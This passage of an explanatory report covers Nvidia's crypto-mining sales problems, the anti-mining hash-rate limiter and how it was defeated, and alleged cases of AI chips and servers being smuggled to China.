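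Nvidia asked the appeals court to review the class certification, arguing among other things that certification pressured a company to settle regardless of the merits (Cygnus, 2026, *Nvidia faces class action battle over crypto-related revenue disclosures*). The court refused on 26 May. According to BLB&G, a mediator proposed the $290 million settlement on 21 September and both sides accepted three days later.

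*Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018 Lawsuit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia denies wrongdoing and that its insurers will pay most of the money. The $290 million settlement is about 14% of the $2.06 billion that the investors claimed as maximum damages. After the proposed deductions for lawyers and administration, shareholders would receive at least $221 million, according to *Nvidia agrees to pay $290M to resolve claims it misled investors* (Richards, 2026). The investors have asked Gilliam to consider preliminary approval at a hearing on 4 February 2027.

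### Did it happen again in 2022?

Nvidia had another, much larger glut when Ether crashed in 2022. Nvidia's gaming revenue for May to July was $2.04 billion, down 44% from the previous quarter. The company took about $1.3 billion in charges, mostly for inventory, which was more than 20 times its 2018 charge.

The fall in mining income probably contributed, but Nvidia told investors that it couldn't quantify the effect. People were also buying fewer PCs after the pandemic, and a new generation of cards was on the way. A further inventory charge of about $700 million that autumn mostly reflected weaker demand for data-center chips in China. The charges show that Nvidia had again overestimated demand, but not how much of the error came from miners.

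By then, Nvidia had become more open about the problem but no better at measuring it, and according to its 2026 annual report, it still isn't.

### Checking the accounts for borrowed demand

An outside reader can't see who buys the cards either, but public figures can show when sales depend on buyers who may soon leave. A natural place to start is the gap between sell-in and sell-through:

change in channel stock = sell-in − sell-through

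weeks of stock = channel stock ÷ weekly sell-through

Suppose the channel holds a million cards and sells 125,000 a week, which gives it eight weeks of stock. If miners were buying 25,000 of those each week and stop, the same million cards are ten weeks of stock. If the miners also sell used cards that displace another 20,000 sales of new cards a week, the figure rises to twelve and a half weeks.

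These ratios give little warning before miners stop buying, because sell-through includes sales to miners as well as gamers. Nvidia's channel looked healthiest in early 2018, when inventory was unusually low. Low inventory during a coin boom is therefore more worrying than reassuring.

The chip designer's own inventory is easier to find, since it appears in every quarterly report. It should grow roughly in line with sales, but in May to July 2018 Nvidia's inventory rose 37% while its revenue fell about 3%. A coming product launch can explain such a gap, so it matters which products are piling up. A rival's results can also help, since AMD's and Nvidia's cards sell through many of the same shops. Before Nvidia's November announcement, news had already come out that AMD had one or two quarters' worth of unsold cards in the channel after the mining boom.

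Card prices, especially for used cards, can give an earlier signal because miners who quit have cards to sell. In 2022, new Nvidia cards in German shops had lost most of their premium by the end of April, more than three months before Nvidia announced its inventory charges.

The network's hash rate lags behind the coin price, so it is a poor warning by itself, but it is more useful for working out what a card earns. In mid-August 2018 Ether was below $300, down from more than $1,400 in January, and the hash rate was higher than in January. A card was therefore earning less than about a fifth of what it had earned at the peak, and hardly anyone had a reason to buy one for mining.

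The remaining step is to estimate how far sales could fall. Over a 13-week quarter:

next quarter's sell-in = current sell-in × (1 − miners' share) × (1 − excess weeks of stock ÷ 13)

If miners who bought 20% of the cards stop buying, and the channel sells off four weeks of excess stock within the quarter, sell-in falls by 45%. Nvidia's gaming revenue for November 2018 to January 2019 was 45% lower than a year earlier. The exact match is luck, since both inputs are guesses and Nvidia also blamed weak demand in China and slow sales of its new cards.

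This calculation is useful even if the reader doesn't know miners' true share of sales. If miners account for 10% of sales and there are two weeks of excess stock, gaming revenue would fall by 24%. With a 25% share and six weeks of excess stock, it would fall by 60%. Even the smaller fall would reduce total revenue by at least 12% at a company that earns more than half its revenue from gaming. In August 2018, Nvidia lowered its revenue forecast by 2.2%.

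## Steering cards toward the buyers they were made for

Nvidia couldn't count the gaming cards that went to miners because miners and gamers were buying the same product. It tried to separate the two groups by selling miners a different product and making gaming cards less useful for mining. It also used its software licence to keep gaming cards out of data centers. Some shops limited who could buy a card.

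### Cards without a monitor port

Board makers began selling mining-only graphics cards in June 2017. The Asus version of Nvidia's P106 had no display output, but PC Perspective (2017) found that its processing cores, clock speeds and memory matched those of the GTX 1060, a gaming card. *ASUS & Sapphire Release Pascal & Polaris-based Cryptocurrency Mining Cards* (Oh, 2017) lists warranties of 180 days to a year on AMD-based mining cards, some of which kept a single monitor port.

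Oh explained why board makers liked the idea of selling miners cards with no monitor port. If they met miners' demand with more gaming cards, they risked a glut of new and used ones when the craze ended. Used cards with no monitor port wouldn't compete with new gaming cards.

Miners had the opposite interest, since they counted on selling their cards to gamers. PC Gamer predicted in 2017 that mining cards would have to be cheaper to catch on. If two cards mine equally fast and use the same power, a miner should prefer the mining-only card only if it is cheaper by at least:

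discount = expected resale value of the gaming card − expected resale value of the mining card

Nvidia tried again in February 2021 with the CMP line, short for Cryptocurrency Mining Processor. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, judged that the 90HX, the fastest of the first four models, would make sense at around $600. It sold for $1,400 to $1,700, according to Xing's figures. The table uses the midpoints of Xing's price ranges for 2021 and, for comparison, Wilson's average resale price for an RTX 3080 that summer.

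| Card | Price | Million attempts a second | Price per million attempts a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMP 30HX | $750 | 26 | $28.85 |
| CMP 40HX | $650 | 36 | $18.06 |
| CMP 50HX | $800 | 45 | $17.78 |
| CMP 90HX | $1,550 | 86 | $18.02 |
| CMP 170HX | $4,500 | 164 | $27.44 |
| RTX 3080 | $1,661 | 97.9 | $16.97 |

At these prices, every mining-only card cost more per unit of hash rate than a 3080 bought from a reseller. Large farms may have paid less by ordering in bulk.

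Resale value widens the gap. Suppose a 3080 earns $9.65 a day, the estimate used earlier for September 2021, and the miner expects to resell it for its $699 list price. Its earnings after electricity costs cover the remaining $962 of the purchase price in 108 days. A 90HX with no resale value takes 209 days to recover its full $1,550 price, and would have had to cost about $800 to match the 3080's payback time.

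Smith and Cutress also criticised the CMP cards for using too much power, but they compared Nvidia's official ratings for those cards with measurements of gaming cards that miners had tuned to save electricity. Nvidia rates the 90HX at 320 watts, the same as the 3080.

Smith and Cutress pointed out that people bought CMP cards because graphics cards were so scarce that even a mining-only card was better than nothing. Nvidia's revenue from the cards then fell by more than 90% in two quarters, which fits that explanation.

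### Did mining cards take supply from gamers?

Nvidia said in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that its CMP mining products didn't meet the specifications for a GeForce card, and so didn't affect how many GeForce cards gamers could buy. Jensen Huang told analysts in May that "CMP yields better" (SiliconANGLE, 2021). Yield is the share of a factory's chips that are good enough to sell, and a chip with a broken display circuit can still mine.

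This claim is more convincing for some models than for others. The 30HX, 40HX and 50HX used an older manufacturing process than Nvidia's new gaming cards, so they didn't compete with those cards for production lines. But DV Hardware's *Crypto market remains strong* noted that they might still compete for memory and for the base layers that chips are mounted on, both of which were scarce.

The 90HX is harder to defend. It used the newer process and reportedly the same circuit board as the RTX 3080. It added to supply only if its chips had faults that ruled them out for gaming, since any fully working chip could have gone to a gamer instead. The 170HX used the same chip design as the A100 data-center GPU and a more expensive type of memory, so it competed mainly with Nvidia's AI products.

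Even if the mining-only cards took nothing from gamers, they can't have freed up many gaming cards. Under the free-entry model, the coin price determines how much hash rate miners want in total, so each mining-only card replaces gaming cards with the same combined hash rate. Multiplying Xing's three sales estimates by the hash rate of each model gives 26 to 27 trillion attempts a second, about as much as 275,000 RTX 3080s. That is less than 4% of Ethereum's record hash rate in November 2021. If Nvidia received only half the market price for each card, it must have sold twice as many, but that would still have been only about 7%.

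### The hash-rate limiter

Nvidia also tried to make gaming cards worse at mining. When the RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021, its driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, checked for signs of Ethereum mining. If it found them, it cut the hash rate, or mining speed, by about half, while games still ran at full speed. Nvidia couldn't impose the limit on cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep using older drivers.

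In May, Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced the same limit for newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Board makers labelled these cards "Lite Hash Rate" so buyers would know which version they were getting.

The table shows how the limit affected a miner with a 3080, again assuming $9.65 a day at full speed and 2021 US electricity prices. It slightly exaggerates the effect because it uses the same power figure for a slowed card as for one at full speed.

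| Mining speed | Profit per day | Payback at $1,661 | Payback at $699 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8.88 | 187 days | 79 days |
| 70% | $5.98 | 278 days | 117 days |
| 50% | $4.05 | 410 days | 172 days |

Miners might still have wanted a card with the limiter if they could get it at list price. The limiter reduced what miners would pay, which helps gamers only if they will then pay more than miners.

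Nvidia had said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in startup software protected the limiter. Within three weeks, the company accidentally undermined it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported on 16 March that a developer driver lacked part of the limiting code. The cards accepted the driver because it was a genuine Nvidia release, and Nvidia couldn't recall the copies people had downloaded. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while most large farms used Linux, and some of its other mining checks still worked. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that Nvidia later restored the limit with a new driver.

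Outside programmers then wore it down:

- **15 August 2021:** TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported that a mining program had raised limited cards from 50% to about 70% of full speed.
- **7 May 2022:** NiceHash, a mining software company, said it could restore full speed on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022).
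- **19 May 2022:** TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported a workaround for the newest version of the limiter, which Nvidia used on only two models.

The full 50% cut therefore lasted less than three months on the 3080, although a weaker limit held for most of another year. In October 2022, a month after Ethereum mining ended, Nvidia reportedly removed the limiter in a routine driver update without mentioning it in the release notes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) cites one owner's test as evidence.

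The limiter did little harm to gamers. Those who mined when they weren't playing lost up to half of that income, and limited cards were worth less to miners on the used market. But there is no good evidence that the limiter got many more cards to gamers. By February 2022, nearly all of Nvidia's newest desktop gaming cards had the limit, yet NVIDIA's *NVDA Q4 2022 Earnings Call* described availability in the sales channel as still low. Shortages might have been worse without it. One test would be to compare resale prices for limited and unlimited versions of the same model, since equal prices would mean miners weren't setting the price.

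### Why AMD refused to limit mining

In March 2021, by contrast, AMD product manager Nish Neelalojanan said the company "will not be blocking any workload, not just mining", according to PC Gamer's *AMD refuses to limit cryptocurrency mining*.

Neelalojanan argued that AMD's new cards were already better suited to games than to mining. The cards had a large cache (very fast memory on the chip) and a narrower connection to the main memory. Games benefit from the cache because they reuse much of their data. Ethereum's mining table is far too big to fit in the cache, so mining speed still depends on the slower main memory. As a result, AMD's high-end cards mined only about half as fast as an RTX 3090.

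No driver update could undo this protection, but it covered only the most expensive cards. The cheaper RX 6800 mined about as fast as the 6900 XT, so miners still had good reason to buy the 6800.

PC Gamer also doubted that AMD could have made a limiter work. AMD publishes the source code for its Linux drivers, so miners could have removed the limit. AMD's policy was simpler, and the company was more honest about what it could control, although Peddie expected gamers to prefer Nvidia's policy.

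### Banning gaming cards from data centers

Nvidia meant its GeForce licence to separate gamers from companies that wanted cheap chips for AI. A GTX 1080 Ti cost $699, while the V100, Nvidia's top data-center card, cost more than $9,000, according to The Register's *Nvidia* (2018). The V100 was faster, especially at the high-precision arithmetic that some scientific work needs, but many jobs didn't need it.

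Nvidia sells its graphics cards outright but only licenses the driver, and a card can't reach its full performance without it. A 2018 change to the license barred "datacenter deployment" of the driver, except for blockchain processing.

Nvidia said that GeForce cards weren't built to run around the clock in crowded server racks. That is a reasonable concern, but mining farms also ran them around the clock in racks, and the licence allowed that. Nvidia's commercial interest explains the exception for mining better, because an AI company that couldn't use GeForce cards might buy a V100, while a miner almost certainly wouldn't.

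The rule worried researchers who had been using gaming cards legitimately. A technician at an academic medical research facility told The Register that it exposed them to legal threats. Nvidia replied that it didn't intend to stop non-commercial or research uses below data-center scale. When asked what counted as a data center, it said there were "many different types" and that they were typically larger, with racks of servers and many users. A university with a few shared machines couldn't have been sure whether the rule applied to it.

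The 25 February 2025 version of Nvidia's GeForce driver licence has no blockchain exception. It covers only cards the user owns and forbids commercial hosting. Marketplaces such as vast.ai openly list GeForce cards for hourly rental, although these terms, read literally, seem to rule out much of that rental, including the rentals behind the Pearl rush.

Nvidia told The Register in 2018 that it would talk to users who broke the terms and try to meet their needs. The clause probably matters most to large server makers such as Dell, which can't risk a dispute with Nvidia. A small company with a room full of gaming cards has much less to lose, and Nvidia is less likely to find out if it breaks the terms.

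### One card per customer

Shops can control who gets the cards they have in stock. According to Peddie, in 2021 the American electronics chain Best Buy required customers to come to a store for a graphics card and limited them to one each. This stopped bots from buying its stock online in seconds.

The purchase limit didn't remove the profit from reselling. Someone who bought a 3080 at list price that summer could resell it for about $962 more, before fees. Even a buyer who queued for ten hours would make about $96 an hour. Paying ten friends to queue would also get around the limit.

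Gamers who lived far from a store or couldn't take time off to wait were the most likely to lose out. A shop that keeps its price low instead of raising it rations cards by time or luck rather than by money. Queues don't increase the supply of cards, though gamers may well consider them fairer than higher prices.

Retail purchase limits also don't affect cards that go to mining farms without passing through a shop. Smith and Cutress described professional miners buying cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors.

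### New uses for old mining hardware

The missing monitor port was a weak barrier. By February 2019, after the mining slump, P106 cards were selling for $75, and people were using them for graphics. BlenderNation (2019) described how the card did the graphics work with a modified driver and sent the picture out through another GPU in the same PC.

TechRadar's *Someone turned an Nvidia crypto mining GPU into a gaming one* describes a much less successful attempt with a CMP 50HX. A Spanish YouTuber bought the card for about €160 and got it running, but its performance was disappointing. Nvidia had left only four data lanes working between the chip and the PC, which is enough for mining but holds back games. Soldering the missing parts onto the board didn't help because the extra lanes were switched off in the chip itself.

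Xing looked at whether the CMP 170HX could run AI models. Nvidia had severely slowed the card's standard 32-bit arithmetic, which mining doesn't need. The card reached 0.39 trillion operations a second, about 3% of the 12.63 trillion its design should allow. The limit mainly affected the instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. When Xing rebuilt the test software to avoid that instruction, the speed rose to about 6.2 trillion.

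In simple tests, the card performed about 50 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a type of arithmetic AI uses heavily. But it reached only about 6.3 trillion in PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use, and Xing found no practical way to fix that.

Xing then ran a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A language model reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, then writes its answer one piece at a time, which depends mostly on memory speed. Xing estimated how fast the card should be by scaling down results from an A100. Even with the rebuilt software, the card read prompts at only 14–45% of the estimated speed. It wrote answers at 39–78% of the estimate, or about 37–75% of a full A100's speed. Rebuilding the software made prompt reading up to 2.3 times as fast, although the paper's abstract reports a more than threefold gain in running some models.

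The 170HX is better at generating text because that depends on memory speed, which Nvidia couldn't reduce without ruining the card for Ethereum miners. But Nvidia gave the card only 8 GB of memory, compared with 40 or 80 GB on an A100. At 16 bits per parameter, that can hold fewer than four billion parameters, far too few for a leading AI model. Xing hoped that old mining cards could ease the shortage of AI chips in China, but estimated that Nvidia had sold only 12,000 to 37,000 170HX cards.

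Whole companies have also moved from mining to AI. CoreWeave, one of the largest AI cloud companies, began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, which mined Ethereum on GPUs. After coin prices fell in 2018, it started renting out computing power. Its AI business now runs mainly on data-center GPUs bought for the purpose, so it carried over its experience of running thousands of GPUs more than the old cards themselves.

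Bitcoin miners can't reuse their ASICs for AI, but their buildings and power connections are valuable for it. In 2024 Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner, agreed to host CoreWeave's GPUs at its sites. Someone tracking only chip resales would miss this kind of shift from mining to AI.

### Telling one computation from another

Gaming, mining and AI all use the same basic GPU operations, such as additions, multiplications and memory reads, so a limiter has to identify mining by the pattern of those operations. Ethereum mining was unusually easy to detect because its puzzle was fixed and involved a distinctive pattern of memory reads. Pearl mining would be much harder to limit because it uses matrix multiplication, and slowing all matrix multiplication would ruin the card for AI.

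Suppose 10 million people own a card and 1 million of them mine. A detector that catches 90% of miners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else slows 900,000 miners and 90,000 innocent owners. If miners then change their software so that the detector catches only 45% of them, it slows 450,000 miners and the same 90,000 innocent owners. The manufacturer can widen the detector's definition of mining to catch more miners, but that will usually flag more innocent owners too.

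The buyer also has the card and plenty of time. Smith and Cutress warned at the launch of Nvidia's limiter that miners needed to defeat only one driver to unlock every RTX 3060. Once someone has written a workaround, others can copy it for free, and writing one pays well. A mining program that charged a 1% fee and ran on a million limited 3080s at 70% speed would have earned its developers about $68,000 a day at September 2021 rates.

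Physical limits last longer than software ones, since each owner would have to alter their own card, and some changes are impossible outside a factory. The 50HX's missing data lanes and the 170HX's small memory remained limits when people tried to put the cards to new uses. But a manufacturer can build in such a limit only where the permitted use doesn't need the missing part. Gamers need fast memory as much as Ethereum miners did, so Nvidia had to rely on software to slow mining on gaming cards. Technical checks on exported AI chips face a similar difficulty, because permitted and forbidden buyers often want to run the same programs.

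## Tracing how hardware leaves authorised sales channels

People move hardware out of the channel its maker intended when a buyer elsewhere will pay enough extra to make it worth the trouble. This is ordinary arbitrage, buying in one market to sell in a dearer one, and it pays when:

price at destination − price at source > transport + conversion + lost warranty + expected penalty

Conversion cost covers any rebuilding the new buyer needs. The lost warranty cost is the discount the buyer gets because the manufacturer won't repair the product. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss. Someone reselling a card in the same city faces almost none of these costs, but the expected penalty for sending AI chips to China can exceed all the other costs combined.

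### When the price gap is wide enough

Nvidia's RTX 5090 has a list price of $1,999, and US rules bar its export to China without a licence. Sellers in China told the Financial Times that the card's price there had risen from 20,000 yuan (about $3,000) to 50,000 yuan (about $7,500) in five months, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026). If shipping, rebuilding and the missing warranty cost $550 a card, and a trader who gets caught loses the whole sale price, a trader who buys at list price and sells at the higher price would break even if caught on about 66% of sales.

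| | At 20,000 yuan | At 50,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $3,000 | $7,500 |
| Gap over list price | $1,001 | $5,501 |
| Left after $550 of costs | $451 | $4,951 |
| Chance of loss at which the trader breaks even | 15% | 66% |

The $550 is a guess, and the calculation leaves out fines and prison. It also assumes the trader can buy a card at list price. A trader who paid $3,500 in a shop would have lost money at the earlier Chinese price, but at the later price could still break even after losing 46% of shipments.

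A crackdown therefore partly undermines itself. If it makes cards scarcer in China, the price there rises, which gives sellers more reason to take risks.

The same rule applies to AI servers, which cost far more. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes an American case over an order of 750 servers for about $170 million, or about $227,000 each. Reliable Chinese prices for such servers are hard to find, so the next table gives the lowest resale price that would cover a trader's costs. It assumes $25,000 per server for shipping and the loss of the manufacturer's support.

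| Chance of losing the shipment | Lowest resale price | Markup on $227,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $252,000 | 11% |
| 10% | $280,000 | 23% |
| 30% | $360,000 | 59% |
| 50% | $504,000 | 122% |

The risk of prison adds less to the cost of each server in a larger deal, because a sentence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of servers. Imagine a broker who would pay $10 million to avoid prison and sees a 10% chance of going there. The expected penalty is $1 million, which adds $100,000 to the cost of each server if the broker moves ten, but only about $1,300 if the broker moves 750. This may partly explain why some of the alleged schemes are so large, although bigger deals are also easier to notice.

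### Scalpers, bulk buyers and used mining cards

The simplest diversions of 2020–22 stayed within one country. A scalper who got an RTX 3080 at list price in the summer of 2021 could make about $720 on it after paying 13% in marketplace fees and $25 for postage. The card needed no conversion, and the scalper usually faced no legal penalty. In 2016 Congress had banned bots that buy event tickets, but a 2021 bill to extend the ban to other goods did not become law.

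The scalper's real risk was still holding cards when prices fell, as they did in 2022.

Scalping was visible because it happened on public websites, so people may have overestimated it. The data engineer Michael Driscoll counted about 50,000 of Nvidia's new cards resold on eBay and StockX between September 2020 and early 2021. Peddie attributed 700,000 cards to miners and speculators in a single quarter. Driscoll's count leaves out private sales and other sites, but those sales would have to be many times larger than his count to account for the difference.

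Bulk sales to miners left less of a public trace. The cards in the huge orders that former Nvidia employees described would never have reached shops. A distributor that normally sold 3080s to shops for somewhat under $699 could have charged a mining farm $1,200, still less than the StockX price. Whether this broke any rule depended on the distributor's contract. An investigator looking for such sales would compare the number of cards distributors received with the number shops received, but only the companies have both figures.

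Miners resold their cards when coin prices fell or when a government closed mining farms, as China did in 2021. Reselling the cards is legal, but buyers usually can't tell whether a used card was run for two years of mining or for a few evenings of games a week. If buyers would pay $400 for a lightly used card and $300 for an ex-mining card, and think half the cards on offer are from miners, they will pay about $350 for any card. Some gamers with lightly used cards will then not sell, which raises the share of ex-mining cards among those still for sale.

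### Gaming cards rebuilt for AI

Converting RTX 4090s for use in servers became a business in China after the October 2023 export rules covered the card. The 4090 is fast, but its cooler is so thick that few cards fit in a server, and its 24 GB of memory can hold a model of at most 12 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Workshops moved the GPU to a slimmer board, often with 48 GB of memory, which doubles the maximum model size.

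*THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), by the American hardware-review outlet Gamers Nexus, describes independent repair shops in China that work by hand, salvaging parts from dead boards and building cards with more memory than any version Nvidia sells. Many of these shops fix whatever customers bring in, including some export-controlled hardware. Gamers Nexus also interviewed someone in the United States who bought graphics cards, stripped them and sent the GPUs to Chinese companies, which breaks American law.

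The best evidence that this trade has raised prices for gamers elsewhere comes from the RTX 4090 in late 2023. US retail prices rose from near the $1,599 list price to about $2,000 around the time the rule took effect. The RTX 4080, which the rule didn't cover, stayed close to its list price, so a general shortage is an unlikely explanation. If gamers' price elasticity was 0.5, the value used earlier as an illustration, buyers for China would have had to take about 11% of the 4090s on sale to raise the price by a quarter.

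That is possible, but other buyers could have had the same effect. Gamers who feared a shortage had a reason to buy early, and shops that expected one had a reason to charge more. The memory shortage makes any comparison harder still for the 5090 in 2026. The 150% rise in China shows strong demand there, and cards that leave Europe for China reduce the supply for European gamers, but nobody seems to have measured how many leave.

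### Why dealers in China sell openly

American export licensing rules also cover re-export from one foreign country to another, according to a court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice. In the American view, a firm in Malaysia needs a US licence to send a restricted server to Shenzhen, just as a firm in California does.

China doesn't recognise that claim, so shops there can lawfully sell restricted GPUs. As Gamers Nexus puts it, "it's just a market". The goods can still be illegal in China for other reasons, for example if someone imported them without declaring them to customs. TechSpot reports that Beijing has also restricted imports of some Nvidia chips to push companies towards Chinese ones.

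Gamers Nexus spent about 20 days travelling through Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan in 2025. The team met middlemen, repairers, users and a professor who stressed that a pile of now-restricted GPUs had been "legally obtained". Several people answered the same question with the same Chinese idiom, "opening one eye and closing the other", which means deliberately overlooking something.

The Gamers Nexus interviews are good evidence of how openly people trade the chips and of the different jobs in the business, but much weaker evidence of the market's scale. Each interviewee introduced the team to the next, so the sample is people who know one another and were willing to talk on camera. Gamers Nexus values the market at billions of dollars a year, but interviews alone can't establish a figure like that.

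### Where a server's paper trail breaks

An AI server is harder to divert from authorised sales channels than a graphics card, because it costs as much as a house and its maker asks who will use it. Someone therefore has to give the maker a false answer, and U.S. court documents describe how this allegedly happens. The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, on the Super Micro case.

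| Stage | Who acts, according to prosecutors | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A company in Southeast Asia, at the request of insiders at the manufacturer | A foreign buyer with no visible link to China |
| Declaration | The same company and the insiders | The company named as the end user |
| First delivery | The manufacturer, through its Taiwan facilities | Servers arriving in Southeast Asia as declared |
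| Second delivery | A logistics firm hired by the buyer | A separate shipment in unmarked boxes |
| Inspection | The manufacturer's auditors, then US officials | Servers apparently still in the warehouse |

Records of the first delivery show the servers arriving where they should, but records of the second omit where the boxes came from. An investigator would need serial numbers from both deliveries to link them. Customs forms rarely help, because the codes for servers also cover ordinary computers.

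Nvidia sells to the server makers, so it is one step further back. Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the supply chain was "very complicated", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

In late 2024 Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that they still had their servers, according to a report in The Information relayed by Fortune (2025). Kozlowskyj points out that such audits can fail if somebody fakes paperwork or puts a non-working replica in place of the real server.

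### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer is a Californian company that builds AI servers around Nvidia's chips. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in New York filed an indictment on 17 March 2026 and a court unsealed it two days later. The indictment charges Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Justice Department's announcement doesn't name the company, but press reports identify it as Super Micro.

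Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, what to order. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought, though news reports often treat it as the value of what reached China. According to the announcement, at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. The full amount sent to China could be anywhere between the two figures.

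Prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers in warehouses to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team, including during an audit in August 2025. They allegedly reused some of the dummies for a US Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummies.

The three defendants are now in very different positions:

- **Sun** pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) takes this from a court filing.
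- **Liaw** denies the charges, as Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports. The trial was due in November. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, says the court moved it to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena.
- **Chang** was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

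Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but prosecutors still have to prove what Liaw knew or did. The export-control count carries up to 20 years in prison.

Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro, and they describe its compliance staff as victims of the deception. The company says it has cut ties with all three men. A grand jury subpoena demands evidence and doesn't mean the company is a suspect. However, Fortune (2026) notes that Super Micro had broken export-control rules before, in a case involving Iran.

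### Other prosecutions

Several smaller cases follow a similar pattern, with a front company as the buyer, a false declaration and a stop in Southeast Asia. Dennis (2026), in *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China*, counts eleven people charged in four federal cases since November 2025. Dennis puts the total at roughly $974 million, but reaches it by adding hardware values to wire transfers and treating allegations as established.

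The legal position differs from case to case:

| Case | What prosecutors say | Legal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | A Texas company exported or tried to export $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips under false labels | The owner and the company pleaded guilty |
| Tampa | A company registered as an estate agent sent 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand; agents stopped another 50 chips | Four people charged, November 2025 |
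| Thailand | Three people sought servers from a Californian firm for shipment to China through Thailand | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| Earthmade | A Californian reseller sent servers worth $300 million to China through Kuala Lumpur | Charges announced October 2026 |
| Singapore | Firms lied to server makers about who would use the servers | Four firms and five people charged |

The U.S. Department of Justice announced the Tampa charges in *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* and the charges involving Thailand in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. The order of 750 servers in the arbitrage example appears to come from the Thailand case. The department uses the word "sought", so the $170 million is the value of what the defendants allegedly tried to buy and isn't evidence that the servers reached China.

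The Singapore case differs legally from the others. Dell and Super Micro servers that may have contained Nvidia chips went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). In November, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, a company director, in a case covering 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026).

Singapore's ministers described the investigation in 2025 as a domestic fraud inquiry that began with an anonymous tip. Singapore isn't enforcing American export controls. The alleged crime is deceiving the seller, so prosecutors can win without showing that any servers reached China. This gives other governments a way to act against diversion without adopting US law, but only when a buyer has lied to someone within their jurisdiction.

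### What public records reveal

Court cases show only schemes investigators have caught. C4ADS, a Washington research organisation that studies illicit trade, looked for others in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. In September 2026 it described three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China (C4ADS, 2026).

The first is direct purchase. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts with companies that had no evident credentials for the work. The average price was about $30,400 a chip, but without knowing the mix of models, it's impossible to say how much of that was a premium for smuggling.

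The second is transshipment, sending goods through a third country to disguise their destination. C4ADS found 50 shipments worth a combined $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of a single AI server.

Together, these purchases and shipments come to $15.1 million. The Super Micro indictment alleges 34 times that amount in about three weeks. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in a document. Anyone trying hard to hide a shipment would leave the chip's name off the form, so public records probably reveal careless and small-scale traders more often than large ones.

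The third pathway is hidden ownership, and C4ADS's example is Megaspeed, a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS traced who might be behind the company and found owners who may have ties to China. Importing the hardware into Southeast Asia was not in itself a diversion, and the possible ties don't show where the chips went afterwards.

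### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed rents out AI computing power from Singapore. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Tom's Hardware. Under Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time, who isn't related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, it committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs in a year. American officials suspect that it sent some of its chips to China. Megaspeed and Nvidia both deny wrongdoing.

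The US Commerce Department started investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). In October 2025, Singapore's police confirmed to CNBC that they were investigating the company for suspected breaches of domestic law, Newsio reported.

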